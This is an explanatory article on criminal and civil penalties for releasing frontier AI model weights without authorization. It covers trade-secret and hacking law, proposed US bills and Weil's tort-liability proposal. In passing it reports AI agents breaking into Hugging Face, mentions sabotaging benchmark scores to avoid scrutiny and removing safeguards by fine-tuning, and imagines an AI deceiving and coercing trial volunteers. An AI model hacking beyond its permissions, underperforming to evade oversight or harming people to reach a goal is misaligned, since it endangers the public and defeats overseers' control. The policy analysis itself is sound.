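# Criminal or civil penalties for releasing frontier AI model weights without authorization

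## Model weights, unauthorized release and the kinds of legal sanction

Some legal penalties for releasing the weights of frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) without authorization are in force in the United States, and others have only been proposed. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release, while others keep them secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Some AI safety advocates have called for prison terms for people who publish the weights of models above a certain capability or amount of training computation. Some critics of that idea think fines and lawsuits suffice, and others think a criminal offence would harm research. Most of the proposals concern US law.

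### Weights and why a release is permanent

A model's weights are numbers set during training. The developer runs the model on a very large number of examples, and the training program adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that a company offering its model only through a website or a programming interface can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. Once the company has published the weights, it can do neither, because users run their own copies on their own or rented machines.

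Taking the file down after a release achieves little. Hugging Face, a large public repository for AI models, can remove a file, but everyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a protocol in which users' computers supply pieces of the file to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, says open-weight models have "no undo button". Large models are a partial exception because they tend to run in commercial data centres, as NTIA points out, and a legal demand to a data-centre company can work where a demand to thousands of individuals cannot. Such demands would hamper casual users of a leaked frontier model more than a government or a company with its own chips.

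Anyone who has the weights also controls the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, and that training is stored in the weights. Someone who has them can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of new examples at a fraction of the original cost, and can then distribute the altered version. Users sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards through prompts ("jailbreaking"), but its developer can still respond. CFG adds that fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can weaken its safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change.

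No court order can undo the release of model weights. A sanction can deter people from releasing them, or punish those responsible and compensate those harmed after a release.

### Whose permission, and who might face a sanction

"Unauthorized release" can mean a leak, in which someone makes weights available without the owner's permission. It can also mean unlicensed publication, in which the owner publishes its own weights without a permission that the state requires. A leak harms the owner, who therefore has a strong reason to contact the police or a lawyer. Unlicensed publication violates only the state's permission requirement, so it cannot be an offence until a legislature or an agency has created that requirement.

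A sanction might reach four sorts of people:

- a company that publishes its own model;
- a leaker, meaning an employee, or a customer with a lawful copy, who passes the weights on or posts them against the owner's wishes;
- an outsider who breaks into the owner's systems and steals them;
- someone who reposts a file that is already public.

The company usually has assets and lawyers. A leaker may have strong convictions and little money, and the thief may be an intelligence officer who will never appear in an American court. The reposter may only have copied a popular download to another site.

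### Damages, civil penalties and criminal penalties

The law provides three main kinds of sanction. Courts award damages in lawsuits to compensate the injured party. A civil penalty is a fine that a public authority can seek without a criminal conviction, while a criminal penalty is prison or a fine after a conviction. The table shows the usual rules in US law, though individual statutes differ.

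| | Damages | Civil penalty | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The injured person or company | A regulator or attorney general | A public prosecutor |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Usually more likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Fault required | Often negligence; for trade secrets, knowledge or reason to know of the wrongdoing | Whatever the statute sets, sometimes none | Usually intent or knowledge, sometimes recklessness |
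| What the defendant can lose | Money, and freedom to continue the conduct if the court issues an injunction | Money, often with an injunction | Liberty, a fine, restitution to victims, and property used in or gained from the crime |
| Whether an employer or insurer may pay | Often, though insurers commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing | An employer often may; many states restrict insurance | Nobody can serve another person's sentence; reimbursement of fines is narrow |
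| Investigative powers | Court-supervised exchange of evidence, subpoenas | Subpoenas and document demands, inspections where a statute allows | Search warrants, grand jury subpoenas, arrest, extradition where a treaty covers the offence |

The last row matters a great deal in practice when nobody knows who leaked the weights. If they appear on a file-sharing network, the company can sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena internet providers, but it cannot search a house. Federal agents can search one with a warrant, and if they learn of a planned leak in time, they can seize the drive before the upload, when a seizure is most useful. Extradition is of limited use because it generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries and that the other government cooperate.

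### What US law already punishes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes of trade-secret theft. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect, which fits the weights of a closed model well. The U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* and section 1832 cover the same acts: stealing a secret; copying, downloading, uploading or transmitting it without authorization; or receiving it knowing that someone stole it. The two sections differ in the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove. Section 1831 requires that the person intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Section 1832 requires that the person intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intend or know that the offence will injure the owner.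 The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) describes the section 1831 requirement as simpler to prove because it involves no proof of injury to the owner.

The third statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), the main federal law against hacking. It addresses how a person got into a computer, and what they later do with the information mainly affects the sentence.

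| Offence | Maximum prison term | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (§ 1831) | 15 years | $5 million for an individual; for an organization, $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |
| Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | 10 years | Ordinarily $250,000 for an individual; for an organization, $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |
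| Obtaining information by unauthorized access (§ 1030(a)(2)) | 1 year; 5 years if the motive was gain, the access furthered another crime or civil wrong, or the information was worth over $5,000; 10 years after an earlier conviction | General federal fines |
| Obtaining protected defence information or Restricted Data by unauthorized access, then passing it on or keeping it (§ 1030(a)(1)) | 10 years; 20 after an earlier conviction | General federal fines |

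Restricted Data is nuclear-weapons information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from its creation. The last offence in the table would apply to AI weights only if the government had formally protected them for reasons of national defence or foreign relations. An organization's fine for trade-secret crime reflects the research costs it saved by stealing, which could be very large for a frontier model. The court must also order restitution to the victim, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and the government may confiscate property that the offender used in the crime or gained from it.

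The outside thief is the easiest of the four releasers to charge. Breaking into a developer's network to copy weights is unauthorized access, and weights that cost millions of dollars to train exceed the $5,000 threshold for the five-year maximum sentence. If the thief acts for a rival or a foreign state, the trade-secret crimes also apply, even to a foreigner abroad, if an act in furtherance of the offence took place in the United States. The longest sentences in the hacking statute, up to life if a death results, are for attacks that damage data or systems. They would not normally apply to a theft of weights, because copying a file leaves the original intact.

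An engineer who sells weights to a competitor clearly commits the section 1832 offence, but the offence is harder to prove against one who posts them online because he thinks AI should belong to everybody. He has no buyer and may not care whether anyone profits. A prosecutor could argue that he intended rival companies to download the file and benefit, but a jury would have to be sure of it. The hacking statute is not a dependable alternative. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not "exceed authorized access" by misusing information that he was entitled to obtain, and an engineer who works with the weights every day is entitled to obtain them. Federal law gives immunity to an employee who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation, but that immunity does not cover posting the secret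 publicly.

A reposter's liability for trade secret theft depends largely on timing. Someone who downloads weights in the first hours after a leak, knowing they are stolen, and passes them to a competitor may violate section 1832. Once the weights have been on thousands of machines for some months, they are hardly secret, and trade secret law offers little protection. The reposter also has not broken into anyone's computer. If the owner originally published the weights, passing them on is ordinarily lawful within the terms of the licence.

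The owner of a misappropriated trade secret can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1836), within three years of when it discovered or should have discovered the misappropriation. It can recover damages for its loss and the defendant's unjust gain. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may award up to twice those damages in addition, plus legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge may order federal officers to seize the material without warning the defendant, but the owner must show that the defendant has the secret and would hide, move or destroy it if given notice. Seizure could recover weights that an employee has on a drive, but not copies that strangers have downloaded.

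Only the owner can sue under this Act, so a hospital that criminals attacked with the help of a leaked model would have no claim. The hacking statute lets other people sue, but only for damage or loss from a violation of that statute, chiefly the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring systems. Anyone whom a leaked model later harms would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and show that the leak caused the injury.

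### Publication by the owner, and the state of the law in December 2026

None of these statutes applies to a company that publishes its own weights, because it cannot steal its own secret and has permission to use its own computers. US law generally leaves the choice to the developer, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes American open releases as "voluntary and one-off occurrences". *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that when the Biden administration put export controls on certain closed model weights in January 2025, it excluded models whose weights are public. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. NTIA had concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, and it recommended monitoring.

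In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to transfer its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties (Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Two weeks later, the government restored access for selected partners. It then lifted the controls, and access began returning on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

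These models were closed and the dispute concerned access to a service, but the letter covered any export of the models themselves. On its face, it would have made posting their weights punishable while it was in force. Its legal footing was uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points to an exception in the export rules for widely disseminated software and questions whether access to a model is an export at all. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer had gone to court to have the order set aside. Hoefer also notes that the government had no published standard for which test results bring which restrictions. The episode established that the government will sometimes claim a power to license particular models by letter, but it did not create a general offence of publishing weights.

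By the start of December 2026, Congress had not created a penalty specifically for releasing model weights without authorization, though several members wanted something similar. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill with criminal penalties for developers who "knowingly deploy an unauthorized system", according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, which quotes CNBC. Whether posting weights would count as deploying a system depends on the bill's text, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*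 (2026) suggests that Khanna had yet to introduce it in mid-November. The same law firm describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's deployment on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. One of its two lead sponsors was still rewriting it in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

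A separate House draft from April would direct sanctions at Chinese and Russian entities that query American models in bulk and train imitations on the answers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. These entities copy a model without obtaining the original weights. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. California's and New York's laws require safety disclosures and incident reports and enforce these requirements with fines, but neither makes it a crime for a developer to publish its own weights.

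A law on publication by owners would have to define which models it covers. Many proposals use a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), because training computation roughly tracks capability and a developer can estimate it before training begins. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a high threshold spares small companies and academics, who cannot afford such large training runs. However, the article recommends using the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, not as a measure of danger in itself.

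## The case for criminal penalties

Since early 2024, advocates and members of Congress have proposed several schemes that would imprison people for defying AI safety rules. One, an action plan funded by the State Department, recommends that the authorities consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models. Most of the others would let an agency refuse permission and would punish people who went ahead anyway. Whether those schemes would make releasing weights a crime depends on what counts as "deploying" a model and who counts as its developer.

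### The proposals

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposed a new agency to license frontier AI, along with a "criminal and civil liability regime". Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, delivered the plan in February 2024 under a $250,000 State Department contract from November 2022. The views are the authors' and not the Department's, according to a notice on the first page. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the plan urges the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations. On the civil side, developers would owe a duty of care that includes safeguarding their weights. They could choose to enter the licensed tier for protection against strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault.

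The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a model bill that it hoped members of Congress would take up. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) presents the draft as the counterpart of Gladstone's recommendations on licensing and liability, though the group did not endorse all of the Gladstone plan. Its press release, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists civil and criminal liability among the key provisions. In *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause review of the draft, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes felonies that carry 10 to 25 years and misdemeanours that carry six months to a year.

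Five U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024, and it lapsed when the Congress ended a few weeks later. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most heavily trained models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

The bill from Sanders and Casar mainly targets development. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a permanent ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced systems would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval before deployment. Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose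 20-year prison term for banned superintelligent AI development*, drawing on the sponsors' summary, reports that the penalties cover attempts to violate or evade the restrictions. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls a "corporate death penalty".

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026, senators from both parties called for criminal as well as civil liability (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). They were responding in part to an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face. In October, the subcommittee's Republican chair, Josh Hawley, and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*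 describes liability for hacking by agents but mentions no separate offence of releasing weights.

| Proposal | Conduct | Who could face charges | Fault element | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan, February 2024, per TIME | Publishing the weights of powerful models | Publishers; no narrower group named | None given | Possible jail; no maximum given |
| Center for AI Policy model bill, April 2024, felonies, per thezvi | Ignoring an emergency order; training after a permit refusal; violating permit conditions; lying in an application | People under an emergency order; permit applicants and holders | Mostly knowledge or fraud | 10 to 25 years |
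| The same bill, misdemeanours, per thezvi | Using or improving a frontier model without a permit; failing to meet requirements; filing a misleading application; sabotaging a benchmark score | Users and developers of covered models | Recklessness for failed requirements; knowledge or intent for the application and benchmark offences | 6 months to 1 year |
| 2024 U.S. Senate bill | Deploying a model after the government has prohibited its deployment | The model's developer, whether a person or a company | Knowledge | 10 years |
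| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026, per Qazinform | Violating or evading the ban or the pause, or attempting to | Individuals and companies | None given | 20 years for individuals |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, October 2026, per MeriTalk | Running an agent that causes hacking damage; failing to build reasonable safeguards | Operators and developers of agents | Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers: knowledge, or reason to know, that it can hack | Prison; no maximum given |

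The Center for AI Policy published a new version of its bill in April 2025. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) lists permits based on private audits, hardware monitoring, civil liability reform, a dedicated office and emergency powers as its main policies and does not mention criminal penalties. The omission is weak evidence that the group dropped them, because its web page for the 2024 bill gave nearly the same list and that bill created felonies.

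### Which releases the proposals would reach

The 2024 Senate bill sets out the steps in the most detail. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or cyber capabilities. Before deploying such a model, the developer would have to run a government-designed evaluation and submit the results. The new office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if it found that the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks. The bill's definition of "deploy" expressly includes releasing an open-source model, so a developer that knowingly published the model's weights after a prohibition would commit a crime.

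A developer that skipped the process would not face criminal penalties, because the criminal clause applies only when the office has prohibited the model. It would face a fine of up to $1 million a day and a lawsuit by the Attorney General. A company that asked and was refused would thus risk more than one that never asked. Mowshowitz noticed a milder version of this problem in the Center for AI Policy draft, where using a frontier model without seeking a permit is a misdemeanour and training one after a refusal is a felony. He wrote that he did "not love the incentives there". A drafter could close the gap by also making it a crime to knowingly deploy a covered model without submitting it for review.

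Another weakness of the Senate bill is that its definition covers only models that are "accessible to users in the United States". A company could argue that a model still waiting for permission is not accessible to any user, so the office had no power to prohibit it. A court might reject that argument as contrary to the bill's purpose, but judges tend to read criminal statutes narrowly.

The Center for AI Policy's draft would require separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment of any model in its "high-concern" class. Officials reviewing an application for a weights permit would consider how well the applicant prevents theft and keeps the weights from people without permits. An open release does neither, but the draft also requires officials to weigh the benefits of open-source development and forbids automatic refusals. Mowshowitz thinks this concession makes no sense,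 because a company that has published its weights cannot trace users, stop them from altering the model or shut it down, all of which the draft calls for. By his account, none of the draft's felonies specifically mentions publishing weights. A company could still commit one by knowingly publishing weights in breach of a permit's conditions or by ignoring an emergency order.

The Sanders–Casar bill would probably cover some releases by owners, because an advanced system would need approval before deployment once the pause ended, and posting its weights publicly would be deployment in the ordinary sense. Press accounts of the bill do not describe an offence of releasing or transferring weights. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports penalties for those who "violate or circumvent" the restrictions, and a prosecutor might try to apply them to someone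 who gave weights to a foreign laboratory so that it could continue banned work. That wording would be harder to apply to someone who handed over the weights of a permitted model.

These proposals would cover few leakers. Under the Senate bill, only a developer can "deploy" a model, meaning someone who trains or fine-tunes a covered model. An engineer on the training team might qualify, but a security guard or a customer with a copy would not. Even the engineer would commit an offence under the bill only if the government had already prohibited the model. If the government had approved the model or not yet reviewed it, only existing laws on trade secrets and hacking would apply, and these are poorly suited to cases where someone with lawful access to the weights posts them out of conviction. The draft from the Center for AI Policy might cover an employee who knowingly broke the conditions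 of the employer's permit, but only if those conditions bound employees personally.

The Center for AI Policy's proposed misdemeanour of using a frontier model without a permit could apply to anyone who downloaded leaked high-concern weights and ran them, but the Senate bill would not punish running them. Someone who fine-tuned a prohibited model and posted the result would count as a developer, but a court would have to decide whether the altered version was still the prohibited model.

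The Hawley–Murphy bill could discourage open releases indirectly. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards into an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Because users can strip the safeguards from published weights, a prosecutor could argue that those safeguards were not reasonable, and a careful company might then keep any model that can hack closed. The developer could reply that someone else had altered the model. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at an October panel on agents' liability said responsibility is harder to establish when several parties have modified an open-source model.

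### Reasons the advocates give

Edouard Harris, the Gladstone plan's lead author, argues that a release cannot be undone. He told TIME that an open model that looks safe at first could prove dangerous later, and that by then "all you can do is just take the damage". The authors were also influenced by how cheaply users who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Harris called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said that the team had spent a long time looking for ways to avoid recommending restrictions on it.

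In the plan, Harris and colleagues argue that risks so severe, uncertain and irreversible call for a wide margin of safety. They recommend several overlapping controls, so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster. Criminal liability would operate alongside licensing and emergency powers. They suggest the emergency powers are needed against fast-moving incidents that could do "irreversible national security harms". They concede that some of their recommendations may be flawed.

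The permanence of a release is a good reason to prevent dangerous ones. Neither prison nor a fine can recall the weights, so permanence supports prison only if the threat of it would prevent releases that the threat of a fine would not. The argument also applies only to dangerous models. Mowshowitz, who supports strict rules for the most capable systems, did not think a leak of GPT-3.5 in early 2024 would have been a big deal, and he expected better models to make such a leak mostly irrelevant within a year.

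Several advocates base their case on companies' incentives. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, said in the center's press release that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully". Hawley predicted at the September hearing that developers would pay more attention to how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The White House had called the safety pledge "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed it because companies could stop considering themselves bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

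These arguments support some kind of sanction, but civil damages might be enough. Hawley's principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", describes a lawsuit better than a prosecution. Murphy comes closer to arguing for prison. He said that the heads of big AI companies should have to develop responsibly or "face prison time for the damage done by their products". His point is that the people who make the decisions should personally bear some of the consequences, rather than leave them all to the company.

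Mowshowitz supports felony penalties because he thinks someone who ignores a direct order to stop work that could threaten human existence acts wilfully and deserves serious punishment. This argument fits ordinary criminal law best. Just Security explains that a crime usually requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A written order helps to prove both. The prosecutor would show that the defendant received and understood the order, and so knew the release was forbidden, but went ahead anyway. She would not have to persuade a jury that the model could have helped someone make a weapon, which might require weeks of conflicting expert evidence.

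The order still has to be sound, and the longer a mistaken one takes to correct, the harder it is to justify imprisoning someone for defying it. The Senate bill would give a developer an explanation of any prohibition, a second review on request and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary, with 90 days each for the second review and the appeal. Together with the first review, that could mean about nine months of waiting while competitors released their models. The bill has no procedure for court review, although general administrative law might allow a lawsuit. Under the Center for AI Policy's draft, a developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

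### Reasons that follow from the proposals

The remaining arguments are reconstructed from premises that advocates accept or from the way criminal law works. They help explain why a legislator might want prison sentences in addition to large fines.

One argument for criminal penalties is that a company may treat a fine as a business expense. According to the Gladstone report, the first company to reach human-level AI would probably take most of the economic rewards, which pushes companies to put speed before safety. If a company cares only about profit and expects to gain *G* from a forbidden release, a fine *F* imposed with probability *p* deters it when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. Under the Senate bill, the fine for a violation that lasted a whole year could be at most $365 million. Even if that fine were certain, it would not deter a release worth $500 million to the company. If the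 chance of a fine were one in two, it would not deter a release worth more than about $183 million.

The actual penalty might be much smaller, because a company could argue that it violated the rule only on the day it uploaded the file. The government would answer that the failure to submit an evaluation continued every day afterwards. A chief executive facing 10 years in prison would weigh the decision differently, since the company could not serve the sentence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a particular person knew of the prohibition and took part in the release, which can be hard when many people share a decision. Congress could also raise the fine, and the penalty calculation does not show why a much larger fine would be inadequate for a company that could afford it.

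The threat of prison also reaches people who have little money to lose. An engineer with modest savings could never pay for the harm a leaked model might do, but could lose 10 years of freedom. This argument is strongest for leakers, and the drafts would do little about them. Legislators persuaded by it would need to create a separate offence, such as knowingly disclosing the weights of a covered model without permission from its owner or the government. The offence would have to cover people who neither developed the model nor sought a permit, and it would not require proof of intent to benefit a competitor.

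A conviction also expresses public condemnation, which a civil fine does not. A company can pay a civil penalty without admitting wrongdoing and describe it to investors as a cost of doing business. Judges and the public can see from a long maximum sentence how seriously Congress takes an offence, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* likens the maximum in the Sanders–Casar bill to existing penalties for unlawful nuclear-weapons development. Condemnation is easier to justify for defying an order than for publication alone. Many programmers regard open publication as a public service, and even Harris thinks it usually is, so making publication alone a crime would lack the broad agreement that exists about theft or fraud.

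Finally, a criminal offence would let investigators seek search warrants and could let prosecutors act against preparations for a release. The Sanders–Casar bill covers attempts. The 2024 Senate bill does not, and federal law has no general offence of attempt, so a developer acting alone who was caught just before a forbidden upload might have committed no crime under that bill. Two people who agreed on the upload and took a step towards it could face a charge under the general federal conspiracy statute.

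Extradition is a limited advantage of criminal penalties, because publishing one's own model is lawful in most places and so would rarely be a crime in both countries, as extradition usually requires. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked TIME whether the open-source community would move to Europe if the United States outlawed large open releases. The Gladstone report calls for the same safeguards in international law, with an international agency to monitor compliance. If other countries adopted matching offences, extradition would become a real threat, but an American statute alone would leave foreign developers free to publish and would encourage some American developers to leave.

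### Disagreements among supporters

Supporters of criminal penalties disagree about how much conduct to criminalize. Mowshowitz accepts making it a felony to defy a direct order to stop, but he thinks the Gladstone plan's proposal to punish breaches of "the conditions" sounds vague and needs a more careful definition. An engineer would know exactly what is forbidden by a condition such as "give no copy of these weights to anyone without a permit," but an honest engineer could break a condition such as "maintain adequate security" without realizing it.

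He was less worried by the equivalent clause in the Center for AI Policy draft, because it covers only knowing violations. He guessed that anyone who feared jail under it would deserve to. He acknowledged that an engineer who disregarded the terms of a conditional approval would often not deserve a decade in prison, and he hoped that prosecutors, to whom the draft leaves the choice, would pursue the people higher up. He wanted the draft to be harsher on other points. He argued that deliberately sabotaging a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny should be a felony rather than a misdemeanour, since it amounts to lying on an application. Jules Robins, another reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed the draft but objected to "relatively light punishments" for some violations that could prove pivotal.

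The proposals also differ on the state of mind required for a criminal charge. The 2024 Senate bill requires a knowing deployment. Hawley first described his own legislation similarly, as a way to charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The bill that he and Murphy announced also covers developers who had only "reason to know". That is close to negligence, the usual standard in a damages suit, and someone who never noticed the danger could be convicted under it. Keith reports that participants in the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent simply because its agent had broken the law, though they recognized that some statutes use recklessness or other standards.

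Proposals also differ on the threshold, which determines how many developers an offence could cover. In the Gladstone plan's worked example, the upper licensed tier begins at 10^24 FLOP, and a model becomes too risky to develop at 10^25. Forecasters estimate GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the example would have prohibited a model that was already on sale. One of the plan's authors later explained that the figures illustrate how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds and are not recommendations. Mowshowitz thought that a duty to keep weights secret should start no lower than 10^25 and more likely at 10^26, the figure in the Senate bill.

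Any fixed threshold will also become less accurate. According to TIME, the plan warns that better algorithms deliver more capability for the same computation, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. A regulator could lower it, but more developers would then need permission, including some with far less money for lawyers than frontier companies. A criminal clause that depends on an individual order, as in the Senate bill, at least gives each developer a specific warning before it risks prison. A clause that criminalized every unlicensed publication above the threshold would leave developers to work out whether their models were covered.

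## The case for fines and civil liability

Companies able to release a frontier model usually have a lot of money to lose, because training one is so expensive. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan US House bill on emergency restrictions, defines a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Companies of that size can pay heavy fines and damages, though a leaker with modest savings cannot.

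### Why money might be enough

A fixed fine may be too small to outweigh the profit from a forbidden release, but a legislature can tie the fine to the company's turnover rather than resort to prison sentences. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine is $600 million, which would deter a release worth $500 million to the company if the fine were certain. If the company had an even chance of escaping the fine, the rate would have to exceed 5%.

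Turnover is a poor basis for fining a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have based fines for the most serious violations on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for a repeat. Such a fine would reach even a company with no customers, because training a frontier model requires paying for computing power. But a 10% fine on a $100 million training run would be $10 million, which is small compared with the possible profit.

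Fines are also easier to impose than criminal penalties. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, and investigators later find internal test results suggesting that it does, but no message showing that any executive read them. A court could well fine the company, because it would only have to find that a violation was more likely than not, and many civil penalties require no proof of intent. In a criminal trial where the jury had to be sure that an executive knew about the results, it should acquit. Federal fines may still take time to collect. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury when the securities regulator seeks civil penalties for fraud. Developers could claim the same right, though the jury would still apply the lower civil standard of proof.

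Experts often misjudge the harm people could do with a new model, so mistaken penalties are a serious concern. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. It published the model that November, after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. If someone had been punished for publishing a comparable model too early, a regulator could have refunded a fine with interest, but no one could have undone a year in prison.

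The threat of prison may also discourage people from reporting problems. An engineer who discovers that she left a server open, and that someone has copied the weights, can help her employer most by speaking up immediately. But if she might face prosecution, her lawyer will probably advise her to say nothing. US law gives her a right against self-incrimination that it does not give the company. Aviation regulators recognized a similar problem decades ago, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own inadvertent violations to a confidential system run by NASA. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

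However, the pilots' waiver covers fines as well as licence suspensions, which suggests that heavy civil penalties can also keep people quiet. Lawsuits have the same effect. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers managing the response to a data breach often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case a plaintiff obtains the report. Removing the threat of prison would make staff more willing to talk, but a company facing a billion-dollar claim would still have reasons to say little.

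### Weil's liability proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to make developers pay for the risks they create in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He starts from a weakness in negligence law. A plaintiff normally has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, no such precaution may exist, and the developer can win even though it should never have released the model. His remedy has four steps:

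1. Courts would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they treat blasting with explosives. The developer would pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care.
2. Courts would take a broad view of which harms are foreseeable, so that a developer could not escape because nobody had predicted exactly how its system would go wrong.
3. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a modest harm showed that the developer had risked one too large for anyone to compensate. Judges usually reserve such damages for malicious or reckless defendants, and Weil would drop that condition here.
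4. Legislators would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities.

Weil relies mainly on punitive damages to deter catastrophes. Nobody can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives the developer little reason to prevent one. Weil would instead make the developer pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller, related accident happens. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. Their case is evidence that the system will harm people to reach its goal, and a more capable system might have done far worse.

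Suppose that such an accident causes $100 million of damage and reveals that the release carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, which no insurer could cover. The expected uninsurable harm is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

The developer would pay $100 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages, or $1.1 billion in total. Without the punitive damages, it would pay less than a tenth of the harm it should have expected.

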